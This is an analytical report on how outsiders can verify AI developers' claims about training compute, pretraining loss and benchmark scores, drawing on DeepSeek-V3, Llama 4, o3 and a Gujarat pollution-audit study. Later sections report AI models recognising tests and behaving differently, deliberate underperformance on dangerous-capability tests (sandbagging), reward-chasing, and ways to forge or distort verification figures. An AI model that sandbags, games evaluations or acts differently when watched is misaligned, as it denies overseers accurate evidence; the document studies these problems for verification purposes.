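Inspectors would need to check few chips if the banned run were large. Shavit calculates that, with a limit of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, inspecting about 60 chips a year out of 100,000 would give a 90% chance of catching a run twice that size within a month of its end. With 10 million chips, inspectors would need to check about 6,000 a year.

Forgery remains an unsolved problem. Researchers have already constructed false training histories that pass earlier versions of this check, and a state might spend more on a forgery than on the run. Shavit suggests making the discloser commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. This is harder when the model generates its own data during training. Shavit's plan also relies on an international directory of who owns each chip to account for undeclared ones.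 It needs secure chips and a cluster that both sides trust, which Cankaya's design avoids.

Fingerprinting traffic doesn't require the AI chips to monitor themselves, so an observer could add it to existing data centres. Cankaya and colleagues would put their device where a data centre connects to the outside world. A tap there makes it hard to get the results of a secret calculation out, but cannot detect the calculation itself. The largest gap they identify is the slack in re-runs. Monitoring training directly would require tapping the much faster links between the chips, or enclosing the whole training cluster within one monitored boundary.

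A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for both the re-run and the sealed room. The discloser turns the computation into a huge set of equations and proves that they have a solution, without revealing the model. The observer's random questions would expose a false solution almost every time. According to the review *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system called zkLLM takes about 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed 2,048 tokens correctly, but checking such proofs takes only seconds.

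Checking only a sample of requests makes this practical for inference. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If none failed in a day, a verifier could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of requests were falsely declared. Newer systems are faster. One from the vendor Attestable, which Xia and colleagues include in their comparison, handles 53 tokens per second on a single H100 for a model with 31 billion parameters. That is about 20 times as fast per token as zkLLM, though on a newer chip and with different settings.

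Training still takes far more computation to prove. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes this to the fact that training is long, involves randomness, and builds on earlier results. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step, which adjusts only a small add-on to a finished model, takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for a full run of 100,000 steps, proving 300 randomly chosen steps would take three times as long as the run.

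*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this burden by proving how well a finished model performs. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test text, so it can't tailor the model to the test. The proof would show that the committed model earned its score, but not how much computation went into training it.

### What exists by late 2026

The parts of these systems are at very different stages of development. Cankaya's exact re-runs work on real chips, but Cankaya and colleagues have tested their traffic device only as a software simulation. It handled about 39 million bits per second, whereas they estimate that a site with 100,000 chips could send out 320 billion. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, since other researchers have built devices that remove hidden signals from network traffic at 100 billion bits per second, and a German stock exchange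 already uses similar taps to record trading. Storage probably isn't either, since even in the least efficient format, the hard drives for a year's traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a site.

Nobody yet knows whether the arrangement would withstand a determined state. Cankaya says the cross-checks between mutually untrusted machines still need engineering tests and deliberate attempts to break them, and that installing the taps and powering the sealed room securely are unsolved problems.

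Companies have their own reasons to develop some of this technology. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", which would tie each output to a specific set of model parameters, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. This would help the company detect tampering by its own staff and let customers confirm that they are getting the model outside evaluators tested. At the meeting, Rinberg presented a prototype for re-running inference. The report says many of the methods discussed are not ready for large-scale use, and it lists evidence about how much computation was used in training as a subject for future research.

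## What published training-compute figures show

A developer can publish enough numbers for outsiders to check them against one another, even without proof of what its machines did. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in December 2024 for its V3 model. Its technical report gave the model's size, the amount of training data and the chip time used, and put the training cost at under $6 million. Many readers found this cost suspiciously low for a model that performed about as well as leading American ones.

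### Checking DeepSeek-V3 by arithmetic

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, the "active" parameters, for any one token. DeepSeek reported that training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.

For each token, training takes about six operations per active parameter. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into the model's prediction, and the other four go into working out how to change the parameters. Therefore

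training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The chips ran for 2.664 million hours × 3,600, or about 9.6 × 10⁹, chip-seconds. Dividing the total FLOP by this gives 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip. An H800 can reach about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for most of the heavy calculation. The chips achieved 35% of their top speed for 16-bit numbers, or 17% for 8-bit numbers, and neither is unusual. On the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek said it used, the run would have taken 54 days.

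An outsider who put all 671 billion parameters into the formula would get a training-compute total 18 times too high. The chips would appear to have run at three times their top 8-bit speed, and the outsider might wrongly accuse DeepSeek of hiding most of its hardware.

The calculation gives a minimum for the chip time. Even at full 8-bit speed, the run would have needed about 460,000 chip-hours, so a claim of 300,000 could not have been true. But the true time could have been twice the published figure, since the chips would then have run at 17% of their 16-bit top speed, which is slow but possible.

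If DeepSeek had reported half as many tokens and half as many chip-hours, the calculated speed would have been the same. Outsiders can count the parameters because DeepSeek published the model, but they have to take its word for the tokens and chip-hours. A discloser that invented its figures could also do this calculation before publishing, to check that they gave a plausible speed. A plausible speed is therefore only weak evidence that the figures are true.

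The calculation also cannot show which chips were used, because Nvidia's H100 and H800 do AI calculations at the same speed. Nvidia designed the H800, which has slower links between chips, for China because US rules did not allow it to sell the H100 there.

### What the published cost left out

DeepSeek's total for training V3 was 2.788 million chip-hours, including the later stages. DeepSeek multiplied this by an assumed rent of $2 per hour to get $5.576 million. At $3 per hour, the same work would have cost about $8.4 million. The technical report stated that the total excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data, so $5.576 million was the cost of one successful run, not of developing V3.

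Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call DeepSeek's count "myopic" because it also leaves out the training of R1, DeepSeek's model for step-by-step reasoning. V3 learned partly from R1's outputs, a method known as distillation. They conclude that V3 cost much more than $6 million.

R1 appears to have been a small omission. DeepSeek later reported, in a September 2025 article in *Nature*, that training R1 took 147,000 chip-hours and cost $294,000, not counting the base model it shares with V3. If the internal version of R1 that taught V3 cost about the same, including it would keep V3's total under $6 million. The experiments were probably a much larger omission, and DeepSeek has not published their cost. The company also acknowledged in 2025 that it owned older A100 chips and had used them for preparatory work with smaller models.

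In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800, and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. This estimate and the $5.6 million figure could both be right, although many people took the estimate as a rebuttal. The published V3 total is only 0.6% of the 438 million chip-hours that 50,000 chips provide in a year.

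### Allegations about chips and distillation

In February 2026 Reuters reported that an unnamed senior US official had said DeepSeek trained a newer model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules barred from China. The official did not say how the government knew. China's embassy in Washington responded by criticising the United States for politicising trade and technology, without addressing whether the claim was true.

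Even if the claim was true, it concerned a later model and didn't affect V3's figures. A more advanced chip would also finish a training run in fewer hours, but the number of operations would change little. DeepSeek usually publishes its models' parameters, so outsiders could look for traces of Blackwell hardware in them. Such traces don't show where the chips were, though.

The same month, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek had held more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts to train its own models on the answers. DeepSeek had already responded to a similar accusation about OpenAI's models when it published the R1 article. It said that V3's pretraining data came from ordinary web pages, some of which contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that it had not added such answers on purpose. That reply does not settle Anthropic's allegation, which concerns a different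 company's models and a later period.

If Anthropic is right, the exchanges would still add very little to a compute figure. Suppose each one contained 10,000 tokens and Claude used 100 billion parameters per token. Producing them would have taken about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 0.01% of V3's training compute. Casper and colleagues would count the compute a developer uses through its own activities, purchases and partnerships, which would include these exchanges but not Claude's training. If the teacher were DeepSeek's own model, they would count its training too. Even a strict and honest account of compute can therefore miss most of what a developer gains by distilling a rival's model.

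### Accounting choices that change the total

The table shows how other choices about what to count could change the compute figure of an invented developer.

| Work | Compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 5 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2 | 7 |
| Calculations repeated to save memory | 1 | 8 |
| Discarded runs | 3 | 11 |
| Teacher model and the data it generated | 4 | 15 |
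| Work done only to reduce risks to society | 1 | 16 |

Reinforcement learning is training in which the model tries tasks and receives a score for each attempt. The developer could accurately publish any of these running totals, provided it described what it had counted. If a law applied above 10²⁶ FLOP, whether it covered the model would depend on which total the developer chose.

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles, the first of which is to count everything the project used, including discarded runs and teacher models. They criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which count only end-to-end training and leave out repeated calculations and discarded branches. The invented developer's total would be about 7 under the Forum's guidelines and 15 under Casper and colleagues' rules.

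Casper and colleagues would exempt the safety work in the last row of the table from the compute count, so that developers don't avoid it to stay below a threshold. But this exemption gives a developer that wants a low compute figure a reason to label more of its work as safety. A developer that wants to report a high share of spending on safety already has the same reason, so neither would have much reason to correct an overly broad safety label. Casper and colleagues would make developers justify each exemption in a form an auditor could check.

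Casper and colleagues also exempt models and data that a developer downloads for free, because anyone else could start from the same point. A company that built on V3 would therefore not have to count V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Without a further rule, a developer could release its own half-finished model and then claim the exemption for it. They suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, for example within the previous six months. They also treat formal partners as one developer, so that two companies can't split a project to stay under the limit.

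Some amounts have to be estimated. A developer that pays for answers from another company's model, for example, usually can't find out how much computation they took. Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates, but even a careful estimate may not show whether a total near the limit exceeds it. If an estimate of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be 30% off in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.17 × 10²⁶. They would therefore require an itemised report that explains the estimates and exemptions, which would also let an outsider recalculate the total under a different rule.

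The sixth principle is to set separate thresholds for compute and cost, because a developer can lower its compute by spending more money. The invented developer could replace its machine-generated data with text written by people, which would cut its total by up to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP but cost far more. A cost threshold could catch this substitution. The last principle is to update thresholds and counting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months, as training methods change.

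### Anthropic's figure and the legal thresholds

DeepSeek published the three numbers needed for the arithmetic check. Anthropic gave only an upper limit, 10²⁶ FLOP, for "most" of the Claude models it released in 2026. IT之家 attributes this statement to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, while 机器之心 attributes it to McCandlish and says Kaplan's essay explains the reasons behind it.

The limit is physically plausible. With 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could train a model with 300 billion active parameters on about 56 trillion tokens, which is about eight times V3's active parameters and nearly four times its tokens. But without the real numbers for any Claude model, an outsider can test only whether such a model could exist, not whether Anthropic's models fit the description.

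It is also unclear what Anthropic counted. According to 机器之心, the figure refers to a single training run, and Kaplan separately notes that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning still need enormous amounts of compute. This could mean that the figure leaves out reinforcement learning, or only that Anthropic uses much more compute in total than in any one run. The difference probably matters more than it did for V3, because developers now rely on reinforcement learning much more. For V3, DeepSeek reported only 5,000 chip-hours for all training that followed pretraining and the extension to longer texts.

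California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which covers the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching number formats. If a Claude model took 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain and another 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, it would be below the threshold on the narrow count but above it under SB 53. Orrick's summary doesn't mention discarded runs or teacher models, so the invented developer in the table would have a total of 7 or 8 × 10²⁵ under SB 53, below the threshold, although Casper and colleagues would put it well above.

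Lawmakers narrowed the bill to exclude models below the threshold, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee, but one model above it is enough to bring a company under the law. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law applies to any developer that "trained or initiated the training" of a model above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for those with annual revenue over $500 million. Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its released models, so it doesn't show or suggest that the company is outside the law, and Anthropic did not say that it was.

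New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵. A model trained with "far less" than 10²⁶ FLOP could be on either side of the European threshold. The published compute for V3's training run is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high American thresholds to an executive order President Biden signed in 2023. At that time, 10²⁶ FLOP was about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. Kaplan argues that better algorithms have since become the main source of progress, so total training compute now predicts a model's abilities much less well. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer that put no limits on its research could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run.

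Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it supports the company's other proposals. But thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee who, writing in a personal capacity, also thought that a large part of the acceleration in AI research came from using compute more efficiently. If Kaplan is right, lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would cover more models for now, but further cuts would be needed later.

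Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments. A threshold for single runs does not limit the total compute used for experiments. A company with a million H100s could perform more than 100 times 10²⁶ FLOP in a year without any one run exceeding the threshold.

In November 2026, California's government recommended company-wide reporting of compute, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers would report every quarter how they divide their compute, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could limit that share to cap AI systems' work on their own successors. These are recommendations to the legislature, and none is yet law. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop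 rogue AI*, supports the plan but warns that the law must define AI research in a way that companies can't evade by relabelling it.

A company could also lower the reported share while doing more AI-run research. If that research used 30 of the company's 100 units of compute, its share would be 30%. If the company then doubled its total to 200 units, mostly to serve customers, and raised AI-run research to 45, the share would fall to 22.5%. The state would need the amounts as well as the percentages to see that AI-run research had grown by half.

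## What published capability scores show

If better algorithms now matter more than extra compute, as Kaplan argues, regulators need a more direct measure of what a model can do. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after its first stage of training. The losses OpenAI published with the proposal fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below a certain loss until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. PYMNTS noted that he set no initial limit and no date.

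On 4 December Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's losses, and argued that a limit based on loss alone would not work. The blogger thezvi had called on Anthropic to publish, but had also pointed out an innocent reason for silence. The company had just sold shares to the public, and securities law made any new figure a legal risk until 14 December. If Anthropic had waited until then, observers could have concluded very little from its silence.

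### What pretraining loss measures

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The model's overall loss is the average over a long text. If a model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4 to four successive tokens, then

loss = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.1 + ln 0.4) / 4 ≈ 1.03

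More than half of the total comes from the one token that the model thought had only a 10% chance.

Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The perplexity here is about 2.8, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's perplexity was about 2.7. 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November 2026, which is a perplexity of about 2.1.

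Pachocki prefers loss to ordinary tests because models soon reach the top score on such tests, and because nobody can write a test for an ability they haven't thought of. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once their loss reached about 0.76. thezvi accepts the account but doubts it shows cause and effect, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

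In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer pace, the November model's successors would reach a loss of 0.70 in about two and a half months. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. A limit in that range would need very accurate measurements, because a developer that overstated its loss by 0.03 could gain more than two months of progress beyond the limit.

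Text is never fully predictable, so a language model's loss has a floor above zero, but nobody knows how low it is. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring large gains in ability, which would make it harder to choose a safe limit by extrapolating from earlier models.

### Equal losses, unequal abilities

Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the index described in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The index combines many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, into a single scale. The table uses the figures that 机器之心 reported from Kaplan's post. The two companies measure loss on different scales.

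| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*), which OpenAI used to teach o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect this improvement because it describes the model before that stage. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

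Outsiders can't recalculate these scores because Anthropic's index relies mostly on its own unpublished benchmarks. But Kaplan's point depends only on the order of the models, and few people would dispute that o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI's curve supports the same conclusion over a longer period. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress in between came after pretraining. Pachocki had also listed this weakness in the original proposal.

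*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A low loss can therefore reassure an investor that a model is fairly capable, but a treaty partner can't conclude from a high loss that a model isn't.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss, using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models of any loss improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

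Ivanov concludes that if the result also holds for the leading companies' closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, but stresses that this is far from certain. The developers of the sampled models were free to improve pretraining too. Under a limit, developers would move researchers and chips to reinforcement learning, which could make progress at a fixed loss faster than 6.9 points a year. Progress could instead fall below that rate if reinforcement learning needs steadily better pretrained models to keep working.

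### Why the companies' curves cannot be compared directly

Anthropic's published losses fall from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model, and 0.225 for an internal model from November. These are about a third of OpenAI's figures, but each company uses its own test text and units, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic's models predict text better. According to Faisal, only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

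Models divide text into tokens differently, which affects their average loss per token. For example, two models might have the same total loss of 200 on a 1,000-character passage. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, although they predicted the passage equally well. Dividing by characters or bytes instead gives both models the same figure. Tokenization may also affect comparisons within OpenAI's own curve, since the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the older figures may not be corrected for this.

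OpenAI measured its losses on a held-out part of its own computer code. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that this affects the shape of the curve, because newer models train on more code and would improve faster on code than on other text. Ivanov's results count against that explanation, since the estimate of 52% hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages or miscellaneous text instead of code. However, Ivanov tested open models, not OpenAI's.

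Microsoft has shown that companies can compare their models directly. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, using the same token system, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. But Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called its access to the text a special case. OpenAI had to trust Microsoft not to train on the text, and outsiders must rely on Microsoft's report of the result.

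### How a developer could distort its loss

A developer that wanted to keep its loss above a limit could raise the measured loss without making its final product worse. Kaplan, as reported by 机器之心, gives several examples. The developer could end pretraining in a way that leaves the loss high but lets later training make up the difference. It could train the model towards a goal other than predicting the next token, so that the loss no longer reflects what the model has learned. It could let the format of the test text drift from the format the model was trained on. Or it could move some ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, after the measurement. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on any text containing one but could still be extremely capable.

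Developers may raise the loss without intending to cheat. They have ordinary research reasons to change their training methods, and under a limit they would have less reason to avoid changes that raise the loss. Kaplan also points out that a developer gives up almost nothing by raising it, since customers don't pay for pretraining loss. As in Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, a test that can be falsified without giving anything up is useful only if someone can detect the falsification. Here, an auditor would have to distinguish a trick from a legitimate choice of method.

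By contrast, a developer that wants to look strong has reason to lower its loss. It could choose test text that resembles its training data, or train on the test text itself.

A shared hidden test set would prevent developers from choosing flattering text or memorising it, and would make their figures comparable. A neutral organisation could collect new text, keep it secret, run every company's model on it and report the loss per byte. It would need to replace the text regularly because models train on recent writing. Ivanov used only text that appeared after every model's training data ended.

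But a developer could still raise a model's loss on a hidden test by changing how it trained the model, because the model really would predict the hidden text badly. The test also wouldn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, or reveal whether the developer had kept a stronger model to itself.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures taken after all training is complete, such as a capability index. That would make it harder to understate a model's ability. A developer could get a low score on a broad index only by making its product worse or lying about the result, and an auditor could catch the lie by repeating the test. But developers usually have a motive to overstate such scores, because customers and investors see them.

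### Choosing which scores to publish

Most developers publish a table of benchmark results with each new model, and they choose which benchmarks to include. If two companies had equally good models and luck decided which scored higher on each of 20 benchmarks, each model would win about ten. Each company could then publish accurate results for only the benchmarks its own model won.

Companies can have innocent reasons to stop reporting a benchmark. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 2020, was once a standard test. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. Understanding AI reports that companies have since stopped publishing MMLU scores, presumably because scores have stopped improving. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't memorised the official answers can't score much above 93%. A reported score of 98% would therefore be strong evidence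 that the model had memorised them, including the wrong ones.

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site rates each model from these votes. The study found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there before it released Llama 4. The public did not see the ratings of the versions that Meta discarded.

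Testing many versions raises the best rating even if none is better than the others. If 27 equally good versions each received a rating with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues showed how large such errors can be by submitting two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that most of Chatbot Arena's voting data went to a few companies. It estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable parameters had together received about 30%. In the paper's experiment, training on this kind of data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. This training teaches a model what the site's users ask and like, which may not help it much elsewhere.

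LMArena, which runs the site, disputed parts of the analysis and said that any developer could test private versions before release. Several of the researchers behind the study worked for Cohere, whose models competed on the same leaderboard, so they also had an interest in the result. But LMArena did not deny that private testing took place, and the researchers' interest doesn't change the statistical effect of picking the best of many ratings.

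Leaked questions can inflate a benchmark score. If a model can solve 60% of a benchmark unaided but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions, it will score 0.8 × 60% + 20% = 68%. An observer can check for this by testing the model on new questions of the same kind. With 200 new questions, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so a score of 60% would be only just distinguishable from the published 68%. With 50 questions, the margin is about 14 points and the test would probably be inconclusive.

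### When outsiders repeat the test

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 announcement reported an LMArena rating of 1,417 for an "experimental" version of its Maverick model, which put it in second place. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta said that it had tried many custom variants and had optimised the experimental one for chat. LMArena responded that Meta should have made this clearer. The published rating was accurate because the announcement labelled the model "experimental", but it applied to a version that Meta's users did not get.

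A similar gap appeared in mathematics. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of exceptionally hard problems from Epoch AI on which earlier models had scored only 2% (Pillay, 2024, *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*). Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's results for o3. Epoch used 290 problems, while OpenAI's result probably came from an earlier set of 180. If the two sets were equally hard and the models equally good, a gap that large would arise less than once in 10,000 tries. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting tools or let the model compute for longer, and that the different problems might also have mattered. An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the released version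 for speed and practical use. OpenAI's original chart had also shown a lower result, close to Epoch's, for o3 with less computation.

The 25.2% may therefore have been a true score for a slower and more expensive model than customers received. Another reason for doubt was that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed this only after the o3 announcement, and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. Nobody could confirm from the score alone that OpenAI had kept the agreement, but Epoch was building a separate set of problems that the company could not see.

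Unequal test conditions also affect comparisons published in 2026. On Anthropic's index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. 机器之心 points out that Anthropic tested Claude at its best internal settings but OpenAI's model at its public settings. The three-point lead could depend on that difference. Outsiders cannot check the lead against Epoch's public index. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party reference page, Anthropic adapted Epoch's method but added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

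Outsiders can't repeat the test on the index's three unreleased Claude models, the strongest of which scored 186.3. Only evaluators working inside the company could repeat it.

### High claims and low claims

A company trying to impress investors and customers may publish the result from its model's best version, give the model more computation than users will get, or leave out the benchmarks on which the model did badly. A company trying to convince regulators or treaty partners that its model lacks a dangerous ability, such as hacking, may test an early version, give it few attempts or withhold useful tools. It could also train the model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The same company can do both, publishing a high score for programming and a low one for hacking, although the two abilities overlap.

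An independent test can refute a claim that a model's ability is low. If a developer says its model can solve at most 5% of a set of hacking tasks and a tester gets it to solve 30%, the claim is false, whatever method the tester used. But if the tester also gets 5%, the claim may still be false, because someone with better tools or more patience might get more. For example, o3 scored much lower in Epoch's test than in OpenAI's.

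A tester who gets a lower score than the developer has not necessarily refuted the developer's claim, since the developer can reply that the tester used the model badly. If the model is strong, the developer can settle the matter by repeating the result while the tester watches. But a developer accused of hiding an ability can't disprove the accusation this way, because it can't show every possible attempt failing.

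Suppose a tester makes 60 attempts at a dangerous task and the model fails every time. Its success rate could still be as high as about 5% per attempt. Even at 1%, a user who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. More failed attempts by the tester would lower the upper limit on the success rate, but only if the model was trying. If it was failing on purpose, 10,000 failures would reveal no more about its ability than 60.

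A low score also applies only to the model in its current state. Pachocki describes reinforcement learning as a way to bring out abilities that pretraining has already created. Tests of GPT-4o could not have shown how much the training that o1 and o3 received would improve a model with the same pretraining loss. A regulator that clears a model needs to test it again after any substantial further training.

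### Models that recognise a test

AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes passing a safety test weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. For example, a safe model might pass a test 95% of the time, and an unsafe model that doesn't notice the test might pass 20% of the time. If unsafe models never noticed the test, an observer who thought a model had a 30% chance of being unsafe would lower that estimate to 8% after a pass. If unsafe models noticed the test half the time and then always behaved well, they would pass 60% of the time, and a pass would lower the estimate only to 21%.

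Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In a November 2026 study, OpenAI researchers compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. All six respected them more often in real work, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57% to 84% of test cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that someone was evaluating them, compared with 5% to 24% of cases in real use.

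The models' behaviour seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed it. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they respected them 61% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text, they respected genuine warnings only 23% of the time. Tests were matched only approximately to real cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. The test was therefore useful for ranking models, even though it gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

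This problem also weakens part of Kaplan's case against a limit on loss. Kaplan argues that such a limit would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be less safe because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, Kaplan cites automated audits of four Claude models given the same later training. Misbehaviour scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the most capable, Fable 5.2. But Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise a test, so some of its better score may be due to recognising the audit.

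## What makes self-reports more truthful

Outsiders can repeat a test on a released model, but they have to rely on the company's own account of an internal security review or a training run it says it postponed. The best evidence on what leads people to report honestly comes from pollution control, where researchers have compared official reports with independent measurements.

### Auditors whom the polluter pays

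Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private firm to measure its pollution three times a year and report the results to the state regulator. On paper, the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

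Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years to test a different way of assigning, paying and checking auditors. They randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions to keep the old system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

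Late in the second year, the engineers took unannounced readings at a sample of factories under the old system too. The table combines the results for all pollutants. Its last two rows assume that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that met the standard, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings that met the standard, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
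| Share of real violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |
| Chance that a "compliant" reading was false | 34% | 8% |

The old audits gave the regulator very little information. A reading had a 44% chance of exceeding the standard before an audit, and still had a 34% chance after an auditor cleared it. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 73% of factories emitted between 75% and 100% of the permitted level. The engineers found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

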